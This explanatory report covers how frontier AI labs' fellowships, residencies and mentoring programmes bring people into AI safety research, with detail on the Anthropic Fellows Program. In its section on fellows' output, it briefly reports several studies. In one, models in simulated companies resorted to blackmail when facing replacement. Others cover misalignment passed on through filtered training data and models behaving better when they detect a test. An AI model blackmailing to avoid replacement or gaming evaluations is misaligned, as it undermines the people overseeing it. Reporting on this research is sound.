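# Fellowships, residencies and mentoring by frontier AI labs as routes into AI safety research

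## How people enter AI safety research and what the labs offer them

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this research happens inside frontier labs, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. The labs also fund, host or provide mentors for many of the short programmes through which people enter the field. A participant typically spends two to six months on one research project, with a stipend and an experienced supervisor, and produces a paper or something similar.

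AI safety research overlaps a good deal with ordinary machine learning. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Interpretability researchers study the inner workings of a trained model to learn how it arrives at its outputs. Robustness researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and for defences against them. Evaluation researchers test what a model can do and tends to do, such as whether it will help a user break into a computer network. Many people also count governance researchers, who study rules and institutions for AI, as part of the field, and several of the programmes accept them.

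### Who does the work, and how many they are

Every large lab has its own safety staff. Other safety researchers work in nonprofits such as Redwood Research, in university groups, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, in safety companies such as the interpretability firm Goodfire, or alone on personal grants. Together they make up the independent field, which covers all safety research outside frontier labs. "Independent" refers only to the employer, so a nonprofit that takes a lab's money or tests its models by arrangement still belongs to the independent field, even if one may doubt its freedom to criticise the lab.

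Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, a nonprofit that pairs new researchers with established mentors, estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. He gave the figure in passing in a forum discussion about rejected applicants, without listing organisations or separating the labs from the rest. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, work on misalignment. His charity had commissioned newer estimates but had not published them when he wrote. The two estimates agree, which gives them some support, but both men know the same organisations and may share the same blind spots.

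According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column from March. That was 3.4 per cent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Dividing her count by Kidd's range would give the labs between 9 and 19 per cent of the field. This share is uncertain because Olson's method is undisclosed, she and Kidd may not mean the same jobs by "safety", and lab teams grow quickly. Kidd said in January 2026, in Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. Still, Olson's count would have to be far too low for most of the field to have been inside the labs that spring.

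Counting papers gives a much larger estimate of the field's size. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 safety papers at the conferences it covered in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics by 20,690 authors, and classed 2,874 of the papers as purely about safety. Many of those authors presumably wrote one such paper and returned to other work. The difference matters when judging a training programme, because a former fellow who takes an ordinary machine learning job and occasionally publishes on safety would be counted in the field by a measure based on papers but not by Kidd's.

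### Why entry is hard

Unlike chemistry, which people enter through a doctorate, AI safety research has no standard entry route. Few university groups are devoted to it and most are small, so they offer few doctoral places. A doctorate also takes years. Kidd still thinks that a computer science doctorate, or a job at a regular technology company, is the best option for many people whom safety programmes reject. He concedes that this advice is unsatisfying for people who, like him, expect AI to match human abilities soon.

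Junior jobs, the other obvious way in, are scarce because there are too few senior people to supervise new hires, a shortage that money does not easily fix. MATS heard this complaint repeatedly when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors well, so even organisations with money to hire hold out for candidates who need almost no supervision. Kidd described the same problem at the labs to Cognitive Revolution, citing managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 people under them and one at Anthropic with, he believed, 18. On teams that flat, each new hire has to justify the extra management time, and employers want people who can soon lead others.

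Employers told MATS that the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. Degrees, interviews and even publications count for less. A newcomer therefore needs the good opinion of an established researcher, but established researchers have little time to spare. A fellowship gives the newcomer a few months of one researcher's attention, and leads to a reference and usually a paper. MATS concluded that fellowships play "a crucial role as hiring pipelines". It runs one itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and it describes the exercise as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Some interviewees also thought three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

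Only some safety jobs at the labs are realistically open to people who come through these programmes. MATS distinguishes research roles, which involve trying out new ideas, from implementation roles, which involve building those ideas into products without making the model worse at everything else. Implementation requires senior software engineers with years in industry, and the labs tend to fill those posts from their existing staff. AI tools also give experienced engineers an advantage, because they notice when a model has written bad code, while junior engineers often accept it. The organisations MATS spoke to expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

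Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that the field was growing by roughly 25 per cent a year and applications to MATS by 40 to 70 per cent. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cites an estimated acceptance rate of 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes. These rates somewhat overstate how much talent is turned away, since one person may apply to several programmes and some applicants are far from ready. But Kidd says that many of the people MATS rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers, and a few have already done safety research.

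Experiments on large models require rented processors or paid access to a company's models, and researchers working alone have to find the money themselves. Cost is less of an obstacle inside a programme. MATS used to budget $12,000 of computing per fellow, and Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that most fellows spent far less. But money does not give outside researchers access to the labs' unreleased models or to the systems that serve their users. MATS reports that building safety measures into a finished product "cannot be studied outside frontier labs".

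### Four instruments

Labs offer outsiders four main kinds of help, which differ in who controls the funding, the selection of participants and access to the models.

A grant to an outside team pays for a research project that the recipients run themselves at their own institution. The lab may choose the recipients or give the money to a separate fund that chooses them.

A fellowship is a paid research placement of a few months, and fellows are usually not employed by the sponsoring lab. OpenAI, for example, gives its fellows mentors, a monthly stipend and computing support. They work remotely or in a shared workspace in Berkeley provided by another organisation, Constellation. They receive credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, according to the listing *Safety Fellowship*.

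A residency is a fixed-term placement with a lab's own teams, usually with closer access to the lab's staff, offices and models. Not all residencies are for beginners. Larkin describes the new Anthropic Residency as a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

In external mentoring, lab staff supervise researchers whom the lab does not employ, often in a programme that another organisation runs. MATS is the largest example. For its autumn 2026 round, it offered fellows $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and nonprofits (MATS, 2026).

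| Instrument | Who pays | Who selects | Who supervises | Who employs | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to an outside team | The lab, directly or through a fund | Lab staff, or the fund | The team's own leaders | A university or nonprofit; nobody, for a lone grantee | Models open to the public |
| Fellowship | The lab | Lab staff, sometimes with a partner | Lab mentors | Usually not the lab | Public models, with credits or a computing budget |
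| Residency | The lab | The lab's teams | The host team | Varies; at some labs, the lab itself | Staff and offices, often internal models |
| External mentoring | The organising body, largely from donations; the lab gives staff time | The organising body together with the mentors | Lab staff, alongside the organiser's own | Usually nobody | Public models and the organiser's computing budget |

Programmes do not always use these labels in the same way. MATS, for example, now has a "residency", which Larkin lists as a salaried post of 6 to 24 months for people with their own research agendas. Labs provide advisers but do not host it, so it is closest to external mentoring in the table.

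A lab's staff can also have a large say in who is selected for a programme that the lab neither owns nor funds. MATS divides its fellows into streams, each selected and supervised by one mentor or mentoring team, so a mentor who works at a lab helps decide who gets in. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows 2,203 applicants through the summer 2026 round. Central screening cut them to 804. The mentors and mentoring teams then reviewed the remaining applicants to their streams and ranked 189, and 126 people received offers.

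### New researchers or new lab staff

Programmes of this kind may enlarge the independent field, or they may mainly supply the labs with staff. A programme may draw in people who would otherwise never have done safety research, but it may also move people from the independent field into a lab. The same cohort can easily include both groups.

There are arguments for having safety researchers both outside the labs and inside them. Somebody has to check the labs' claims about their own models, and outside researchers can do this without a lab being able to fire them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported that in October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired warned that their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts. Researchers spread over dozens of employers are also more likely to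 pursue ideas that no lab has a use for. But research moves faster at the labs, where staff work directly on the newest models and can put a finding into a product that many people use, so a researcher who moves to a lab may well get more done there.

Testing this requires following individuals. If a software engineer who would have stayed at a bank completes a fellowship and joins a nonprofit, the independent field gains a researcher. If she joins the sponsoring lab instead, the lab gains a researcher and the independent field loses no one. If a nonprofit researcher completes the same fellowship and joins the lab, the independent field loses a researcher because of the programme, unless he would have joined the lab anyway, in which case the programme at most changed when he moved. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing each participant's job before the programme, their job a year or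 more afterwards, and what they would have done without it. A placement rate that combines lab and nonprofit jobs can't distinguish them.

It is hard to know what participants would have done without these programmes, and the people who run them do not assume that they are converting outsiders. Kidd says that MATS gives priority to speeding up people who are already heading into the field. He expects that without programmes like his, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with many safety organisations and hope that a mentor answered their emails. If that is right, many participants were already on their way into safety research, and the programmes' effect on the independent field depends heavily on where those people would otherwise have settled.

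## The Anthropic Fellows Program

In the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic researchers supervise people from outside the company on a research project that now lasts four months. Anthropic reported in autumn 2026 that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025, and that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts had joined its staff to work full-time on safety. Those figures are directly relevant to whether labs enlarge the independent field or recruit from it, but they leave a lot out. The first fellows all worked on safety, whereas applicants can now choose projects that make Anthropic's models more capable.

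### From a pilot to several cohorts a year

Anthropic announced the programme in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work for six months from March 2025. Its researchers had already been supervising outsiders less formally, and had finished about a dozen projects with them in the previous year. Anthropic said that many talented engineers and researchers were interested in safety but unsure how to move into the field. It hoped that funding and mentoring them would "expand the pool of researchers working at the frontier of AI safety". The programme was mainly for mid-career technical professionals, though people at any stage could apply.

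Anthropic offered each pilot fellow $2,100 a week and access to benefits. The cohort also shared a research budget of about $10,000 per fellow per month for computing, data from human participants and other costs. Fellows had shared workspaces in the Bay Area and London, and could regularly visit Anthropic's offices but did not work from them. They could use only publicly available models, either open-source ones or commercial ones accessed through a public API.

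For the autumn 2025 cohort, Anthropic cut the placement to two months and offered a four-month extension to fellows whose collaboration was going well. This let mentors end a weak match early, but fellows could not count on an income beyond the second month. For the cohorts that began in May 2026, Anthropic settled on four months and raised the stipend to $3,850 a week.

| | First cohort, from March 2025 | Autumn 2025 cohort | Safety cohorts from May 2026 |
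|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly stipend in the US | $2,100 | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Research budget per fellow | About $10,000 a month | Amount not stated | About $15,000 a month |
| Length | 6 months | 2 months, with a possible 4 more | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Place of work | Shared workspaces in the Bay Area and London | Berkeley or London; remote work in Canada | Berkeley or London; remote work in the US, UK or Canada |
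| Models and computing | Public APIs and open-source models only | External infrastructure | "Primarily" external infrastructure |

The new stipend is worth about $200,000 a year, up from $109,000. Because placements are shorter, a fellow's total pay has risen much less, from roughly $55,000 over six months to $67,000 over four. The research budget for a whole placement is still $60,000, now provided at $15,000 a month for four months instead of $10,000 a month for six. MATS pays its fellows a living stipend of $5,000 a month, less than a third of what Anthropic pays.

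Anthropic pays British fellows £2,310 a week. At the exchange rate implied by its newest pay scales, that is about $3,100, a fifth less than the $3,850 that fellows in the US receive. The new scales, for economics and policy fellows who start in January 2027, are higher and more even between countries, at $4,615 or £3,440 a week. Engineering fellows who start in the same month will still get $3,850, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a copy of Anthropic's notice on the job site WFH.team. Anthropic also offered safety fellows $3,850 in its notice for cohorts from July 2026 onwards, but its autumn announcement gives no figure.

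The cohorts have grown quickly. The autumn 2025 cohort had 32 fellows, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 forum guide. If the first cohort kept to its planned size, at least 150 of the about 200 fellows joined after the first and autumn 2025 cohorts. Anthropic now starts several cohorts a year and considers applications as they come in. It has also adapted the format for senior people in its new Residency.

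Many foreign researchers cannot take part. Anthropic sponsors visas for its staff but not for its fellows, who must already have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, or obtain it on their own. For the pilot, Anthropic was willing to consider people based in other countries case by case.

### From application to job offer

Constellation, whose Berkeley workspace OpenAI's fellows also use, manages applications and interviews for the safety track on Anthropic's behalf. It also supports the safety and security fellows during the programme.

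Anthropic described its selection process in most detail for the autumn 2025 cohort. Applicants filled in a form and named referees who had worked with them. They then took a 90-minute Python programming test, in which they reorganised code and adapted it to new requirements, while Anthropic collected written comments from their referees. The next stage was a 55-minute programming interview that involved no machine learning. In the final round, candidates discussed research ideas for 15 minutes with a team lead from Anthropic's Alignment Science group. They also had five hours to complete a research project at home, followed by a 30-minute review. Anthropic spoke to their referees during this round.

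Apart from references, candidates had to show strong programming skills before anyone tested their research judgement. That order suits experienced engineers who have done little research, and Anthropic's stated goal for that cohort was to help engineers from industry acquire research skills. Its 2026 notices list much the same stages but omit the details, so the individual tests may have changed.

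Anthropic says it cares much more about research ability than credentials. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or machine learning experience, and past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, recommended the January 2027 cohort to students about to graduate, a much younger group than the mid-career professionals in the pilot.

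The programme is harder to enter than its formal requirements suggest. According to the *Roadmap* guide, the 32 fellows of autumn 2025 came from more than 2,000 applications, an acceptance rate of 1.6 per cent or lower. MATS accepted 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. *Roadmap* also suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that the median entrant to a full-time safety fellowship has a first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference or an equivalent achievement. If that is true of Anthropic's fellows, many of them could probably have found research work without the programme. Anthropic has given no acceptance rate for the larger cohorts of 2026.

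Anthropic admits fellows before matching them with mentors, whereas at MATS, mentors help select the people in their own streams. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas to the new fellows, who choose among them and then shape the project with the mentor. In October 2025 this took several hours, and even fellows who were starting later had to attend. The ideas come from Anthropic's researchers and fit the company's research priorities, which may affect the range of topics that newcomers learn to study.

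Some of the safety mentors study scalable oversight, which means keeping models helpful and honest once they surpass people at a task. Others work on robustness, or on AI control, which means keeping models harmless in hostile or unfamiliar situations. A third group builds "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw for researchers to study. Other mentors work on interpretability, security, and model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should take into account.

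Pilot fellows had weekly research meetings with their mentors and could message them on Slack between meetings. In the current programme, mentors also visit the shared workspaces. Anthropic does not employ the fellows during the programme. In autumn 2025, an outside company employed them and gave them access to health insurance and a retirement plan.

Anthropic aimed for every pilot fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper. Its current aim, a public output "like a paper", is slightly broader. Publication helps fellows who want to work elsewhere, because other employers can judge the paper for themselves. But only Anthropic has also tested the fellow's programming, questioned their references and watched four months of their daily work. MATS found that employers trust this kind of direct experience more than anything else, so Anthropic has an advantage over any other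 organisation that wants to hire the same person.

Anthropic has never guaranteed its fellows a job. In the pilot announcement, it said only that a strong performance might show that someone would fit in well, and that several of its staff had started as outside collaborators. It has kept nearly the same wording since, but its description of a suitable applicant has changed. For the pilot, Anthropic looked for people excited about doing safety research full-time after the fellowship, without specifying where. Since autumn 2025, its notices for safety fellows have also mentioned interest in "a full-time role at Anthropic".

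Someone who would rather work at a university or a government institute can still apply. But the new wording may discourage such people, and it gives those who do apply a reason not to mention their plans. It also makes the hiring figures harder to interpret, because if Anthropic selects people partly for wanting to work there, many of those it later hires may have planned to join before the fellowship.

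### What the fellows have produced

In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported one of the programme's early results, an effect they called subliminal learning. They trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The sequences had nothing to do with owls, but the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data. The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model. The finding matters because developers often train new models on text generated by older ones, and removing objectionable passages from that text may not make it safe.

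Two other fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked with Anthropic's Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey on tools for tracing circuits, which the fellows released as open source. The tools produce attribution graphs, diagrams that partly reveal the steps a model took internally to arrive at an output. Researchers can annotate the graphs and test an explanation by changing the value of an internal feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected. The tools are probably among the programme's most useful outputs for the independent field, because researchers outside the labs can use them for interpretability work on supported models without access to a lab's internal models.

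Anthropic also lists Petri among the fellows' work, but doesn't say how the fellows and its own staff divided that work. Petri is an open-source tool for automated audits, in which AI agents create test situations for another model. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and published a second version in January 2026, with 70 new scenarios and better protection against eval-awareness, a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. A model that notices may behave better than it otherwise would, which would make the audit misleading. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of how easy it is to tell Petri's transcripts from records of real use, and whether giving the auditing agent real resources makes the tests more convincing.

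Anthropic uses at least one result from the program in its own products. A fellow developed a quick response to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The method can block a whole class of attacks based on only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls the work "a key component" of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections for its more dangerous models. The project may be older than the fellowship. Anthropic's blog has a paper on the same idea from November 2024, four months before the first cohort began, so the company may be counting an earlier collaborator as a fellow.

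Some of the research serves Anthropic's products less directly. Fellows tested 16 models from several labs in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails on their own. The models sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's. An outside safety group might well have chosen to run the same study, since it compares competitors' models and its results are unflattering to the whole industry.

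The best evidence that the fellows' work is used comes from Anthropic, which relied on the jailbreak research for its safeguards and has continued to develop Petri. Outside researchers can also use the published tools, but Anthropic does not report in its announcements how many do. That number would be worth knowing, because a fellow who joins Anthropic after four months may still have given independent researchers a tool or finding they would otherwise lack, and career statistics do not capture that benefit.

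### Publications and hires

A fellowship's conversion rate is the share of its participants whom the sponsoring lab later hires. Anthropic has published several versions of this figure and of the share of fellows who write papers, and the wording differs in small but important ways.

| Where the figures appeared | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement for the May and July 2026 cohorts | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% of the first cohort joined full-time |
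| Safety notices for cohorts in the same months | Over 80% in "previous cohorts" produced papers | Over 40% in previous cohorts received an offer |
| Reinforcement learning notice for September 2026 | Over 80% in "one of our earlier cohorts" produced papers | 25–50% in previous cohorts received an offer |
| Safety announcement for the January 2027 cohort | Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined full-time |

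The first row comes from an announcement that Anthropic later replaced with new figures. Both shares are lower in the new version, but that is weak evidence that the programme has become less productive or that Anthropic has become choosier, because the first cohort was very small. If it had the planned 10 to 15 members, "over 40 per cent" could mean as few as five people, and one person more or fewer would have changed the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The later figures cover many more fellows, so they are a better guide to what an applicant can expect.

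Recent fellows have also had less time to start new jobs or publish papers, which often appear months after the research ends. Members of the July 2026 cohort were due to finish only in November, after Anthropic had published its new figures. If Anthropic included them when it calculated the share of fellows with published work, that share should rise as their papers come out. The two measures also differ slightly, because a fellow may have produced a paper but not yet published it.

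Anthropic has been inconsistent about which cohorts the older figures describe. It attributed the 80 per cent figure first to its "first cohort", then to its "previous cohorts", and later to "one of our earlier cohorts". The last version is the most modest and is consistent with a lower average across the whole programme.

Anthropic also sometimes reports the share of fellows who received a job offer (25 to 50 per cent) and sometimes the share who accepted one (over 35 per cent). The range probably reflects differences between cohorts. If it does, and both figures cover the same fellows, then at most half of all fellows received an offer, so at least 70 per cent of those with an offer accepted it. The true acceptance rate could be a good deal higher. On these assumptions, whether a fellow joins Anthropic depends mostly on whether Anthropic makes an offer.

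Anthropic gives thresholds such as "over 35 per cent" instead of counts, and it does not disclose how many fellows it included in each calculation or how many offers it made. It says that it has supported "many more" fellows to work full-time on safety at other organisations, which could mean that they outnumber the fellows it hired or only that there are many of them. Those organisations may include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and fellows who joined those labs would not add to the independent field. Some former fellows have presumably left safety research or returned to their studies.

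Anthropic also doesn't publish what its fellows did beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how many of the fellows it hired came from the independent field. It must know most of this, since every fellow applied with a CV, and it could publish a summary by type of employer without naming anyone.

### Security, engineering and capability work

Anthropic added a separate AI security track for the cohorts from May 2026 and ran it in partnership with the safety track. It wanted these fellows to speed up the use of AI to defend software and infrastructure, and it favoured applicants who had found vulnerabilities themselves or had experience attacking systems to test their security. Much of this work counts as safety research, because helping people break into computer networks is one of the main ways an advanced model could cause serious harm.

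Even so, the boundary is not always clear. The fellows Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian built AI agents that searched for weaknesses in smart contracts, the programs that move money on a blockchain. The agents found weaknesses worth $4.6 million to an attacker, as well as two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic presents the project as evidence that AI can already carry out profitable attacks without human help, which is a useful warning. But it also presents the project to applicants for its machine learning systems track as a model of engineering-heavy work. Alwin Peng, who helped supervise the project, is one of that track's mentors.

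In 2026 Anthropic opened the programme to teams across the company. In June, Rumage (2026) reported in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that the programme no longer focused exclusively on safety and had five tracks: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and society. The economics and society track has since become a fellowship on economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute.

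Machine learning systems fellows work on the software and hardware that models run on. They might write a simulator for specialised AI chips, adapt an open-source project to run on different chips, or build infrastructure for other fellows' experiments. Whether this work helps safety depends on how people use it.

The reinforcement learning track is closer to Anthropic's main business. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns to do what scores well. An environment is a set of tasks with its scoring rules. Anthropic's list of possible projects includes environments for safety-related tasks, but also environments that "improve Claude models at capabilities" in the fellow's own area of expertise. A fellow trained as a chemist could spend four months making Claude better at chemistry. Other projects would improve training data or algorithms, which could also make a model more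 capable without making it safer.

Anthropic itself draws this distinction, supporting fellows on "capabilities-focused projects" directly while Constellation supports those working on safety and security. In 2026 Anthropic said it was working to separate the two kinds of application. By the time it recruited for January 2027, it was advertising the systems and reinforcement learning tracks together on their own page, with a workspace in San Francisco instead of Berkeley and London.

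Anthropic's description of the programme has changed accordingly. Early in 2026 it said the programme existed to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". In its later notices for engineering fellows, the aim is to "foster AI research and engineering talent". Safety applicants should be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. As motivation, engineering applicants need only want AI to be "safe and beneficial for society as a whole". They should also be keen to move into empirical AI research, but this requirement does not mention safety.

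The programme as a whole is therefore no longer a safety programme, although its safety and security tracks still are. Better training methods arguably help safety research indirectly, since Anthropic needs highly capable models to do relevant work. But if that were enough, nearly everything the company does would count as safety research, and the term would no longer distinguish a fellow who looks for hidden flaws in a model from one who improves its test scores.

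Anthropic does not say how many fellows each track has. The systems and reinforcement learning notices cover cohorts starting in July 2026 or later, so most of the 200 fellows it reported in autumn 2026 had probably worked on safety or security. Future totals will be harder to interpret unless Anthropic reports the tracks separately.

The expansion could also affect people who apply because they care about safety. For the September 2026 cohort, Anthropic planned to consider every candidate for all five tracks by default, although it asked for their preferences. A strong engineer who hoped to work on alignment might have received an offer to build training environments instead. Such an offer would have been hard to refuse for someone with no other way into the field, because the position was well paid. Anthropic does not report how often candidates received offers for tracks they had not preferred.

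Anthropic has also begun to use the word "fellow" for a different kind of placement, in a separate programme that runs from January to May 2027. In *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, it advertises for philosophers, lawyers, economists and other scholars to evaluate and improve Claude's reasoning in their subjects. They will receive between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months, at least one and a half times what a safety fellow earned in 2026. They will also have access to Anthropic's internal evaluation tools, while safety fellows still work mainly with models and infrastructure from outside the company.

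## Residencies inside the labs

Residents work on a lab's teams, whereas Anthropic's safety fellows are based elsewhere. Some labs also employ their residents directly. By the end of a residency, several people at the lab may know the resident's work, which is a considerable advantage when the lab is hiring.

The older residencies offered general training in machine learning. Google and OpenAI used them to bring in people from other sciences, with no particular emphasis on safety. Anthropic's new residency is for people who want to make AI safe, but applicants must already have led ambitious technical work.

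### Google's year of training

Google created its 12-month residency in 2015 to train researchers in deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's large models. Applicants needed a technical degree or equivalent experience, and Google sponsored visas for eligible applicants. Residents included an epidemiologist, a theoretical physicist and a new MIT graduate. They chose projects from a list or proposed their own. In *My Year at Brain*, Raffel likened the residency to a year of a PhD, but at Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups.

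*The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) reports that the first class had published more than 30 papers at leading venues by July 2017. Metz and Liu had both been residents and had stayed at Google. Many of their classmates also took full-time jobs at Google Brain, while others began doctorates at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. One of them, Melody Guan, had planned to do a doctorate in statistics but chose computer science because of the residency.

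The programme grew from 27 residents in 2016 to nearly 100, from nine locations, by late 2019. *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019) reported that former residents went on to doctorates, academia, nonprofits and industry, and that "many" became Google researchers. Neither account gives a number, so a conversion rate cannot be calculated.

Some residents worked on topics close to safety. Jacob Buckman studied how classifiers can resist adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, and Sara Hooker worked on the transparency of algorithms. But most of the projects Google publicised were on subjects such as translation, robotics, health and music.

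Google appears to have ended the residency some time after 2019 and does not seem to have explained why. The nearest current equivalent is probably Google DeepMind's Student Researcher Program, which offers paid internships of 12 to 24 weeks with a host team in a Google office. Applicants must be enrolled at a university, so a mid-career physicist or engineer cannot use it to change fields.

### OpenAI's route into the company

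OpenAI's residency has always been a way of recruiting staff. OpenAI described the programme as "a pathway to a full-time role at OpenAI" for researchers and engineers who did not yet work on AI when it announced the first six-month cohort, for April 2022. The residency replaced two earlier programmes, Scholars and Fellows. Residents would spend less time on a curriculum and more on OpenAI teams' existing projects.

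OpenAI had hired more than 20 people through its mentoring programmes in the previous three years, and they made up one in six of its technical staff. This suggests that OpenAI, which had perhaps 120 or 130 technical staff, had relied heavily on these programmes for hiring. It did not say how many people had taken part, so the share of participants it hired cannot be calculated. Only some of these recruits went into safety. Of the three former participants OpenAI quoted in its announcement, Jonathan Ward was about to join the alignment team, and the other two worked on applications and on models that handle more than one type of data.

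By 2025 OpenAI was taking about 30 residents a year, according to the Fortune article *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025). Residents were full employees with benefits and a salary of $210,000 a year, or about $105,000 for the six-month residency. Lazarus wrote that nearly every resident who performed well received a job offer, and the programme's manager, Jackie Hehir, said that everyone offered a job so far had accepted.

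OpenAI decides which residents have performed well, so it could be hiring only half of its residents, even though these figures suggest a conversion rate close to 100 per cent. The acceptance rate is more informative, since it means that no resident OpenAI wanted to keep had left for a university, a nonprofit or another lab. But few residents can have come from the independent field. Hehir said that OpenAI looked to fields such as physics and neuroscience rather than to people seeking doctorates in AI or employees of other labs.

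OpenAI raised the salary to $220,000 for the 2026 round, according to its listing, which has since expired. It was more guarded about jobs, saying only that it might consider "some" residents for full-time roles, depending on their performance and business needs. It is unclear whether there will be a 2027 round.

Anthropic also had an earlier residency, advertised in *Resident*, a job notice that was online by April 2024. It offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months of research with a mentor. Unlike Google and OpenAI, Anthropic looked for applicants who cared about making AI safe, and it preferred those who would consider a full-time job there afterwards. At the end of 2024 Anthropic launched its Fellows Program for much the same group, and the older residency seems to have lapsed.

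| Residency | Length | Pay, as an annual rate | Intended applicants | Published hiring results | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from 2016 | 12 months | Not stated | People with a technical degree or equivalent experience | "Many" stayed | Apparently ended |
| OpenAI, from 2022 | 6 months | $210,000 in 2025; $220,000 for 2026 | Researchers and engineers from outside AI | Nearly all who performed well received offers; all accepted | 2026 listing closed; next round unclear |
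| Anthropic, by 2024 | 6–12 months | Not stated | Experienced researchers and engineers from other fields | None | Apparently lapsed |
| Anthropic, from autumn 2026 | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 | Established technical leaders | None yet | Applications closed on 22 November |

### The Anthropic Residency

Anthropic is recruiting professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers (usually one rank above senior) for its new residency. Applicants need no background in machine learning. Each resident works with an Anthropic mentor on a problem that the company's researchers have outlined and that suits the resident's interests. Residents get a computing budget, time set aside to study machine learning and safety research, and access to frontier models, though Anthropic does not say whether these include unreleased ones.

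Applicants can request a residency of six weeks, three months or six months. At the advertised rates, a six-week resident would earn roughly $40,000 to $58,000, and a six-month resident $175,000 to $250,000. These rates are about 1.75 to 2.5 times what Anthropic pays its safety fellows. Unlike the fellows, British residents are paid about as much as American ones. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a job site's automatic summary of the London notice, gives the pay as £265,000 to £375,000 a year, or about $355,000 to $503,000 at the exchange rate implied by Anthropic's newest fellowship pay scales.

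Residents' pay is close to the salaries of permanent staff. Anthropic advertised one permanent post, which called for some familiarity with safety research, at a salary of $315,000 to $340,000. Permanent staff also receive shares, which Anthropic does not mention among the terms for residents. So an established researcher can try the work for a few months without taking a beginner's stipend, but will probably earn more by joining the permanent staff.

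The named mentors include Ethan Perez, who leads the Alignment Science team, and Evan Hubinger, whose team stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work. Hubinger previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent nonprofit. Some residents may not work on safety. Besides alignment and security, Jobmeerkat lists machine learning systems and reinforcement learning among the teams that take residents. Those last two are also the areas in which Anthropic's fellows may work on making its models more capable.

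Anthropic wants every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time after the residency, "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". This is broader than its recent notices for safety fellows, which mention interest in a job at Anthropic and no other employer. But "elsewhere" could be another frontier lab, and "AI research" need not be safety research, so a resident could meet the aim without going into safety research outside the labs.

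Whether residents move into permanent jobs may depend as much on location as on Anthropic's intentions. The company prefers residents to work in its San Francisco offices but allows remote work, especially for shorter placements. Most of its permanent research jobs require a move to San Francisco. A professor in Edinburgh with school-age children might well accept six weeks of remote work but turn down a permanent job. Anthropic had no results to publish by early December 2026, as applications had closed only two weeks before.

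### Why Anthropic wants senior people

Google's residents could be new graduates, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the right person for its residency might be fresh out of high school. Anthropic's residency is for senior people in quantitative fields. Anthropic argues that as models become more capable, the most valuable skills in AI research are increasingly framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing. Senior people often have those skills already, and the residency is meant to teach them enough about frontier AI to apply those skills to it.

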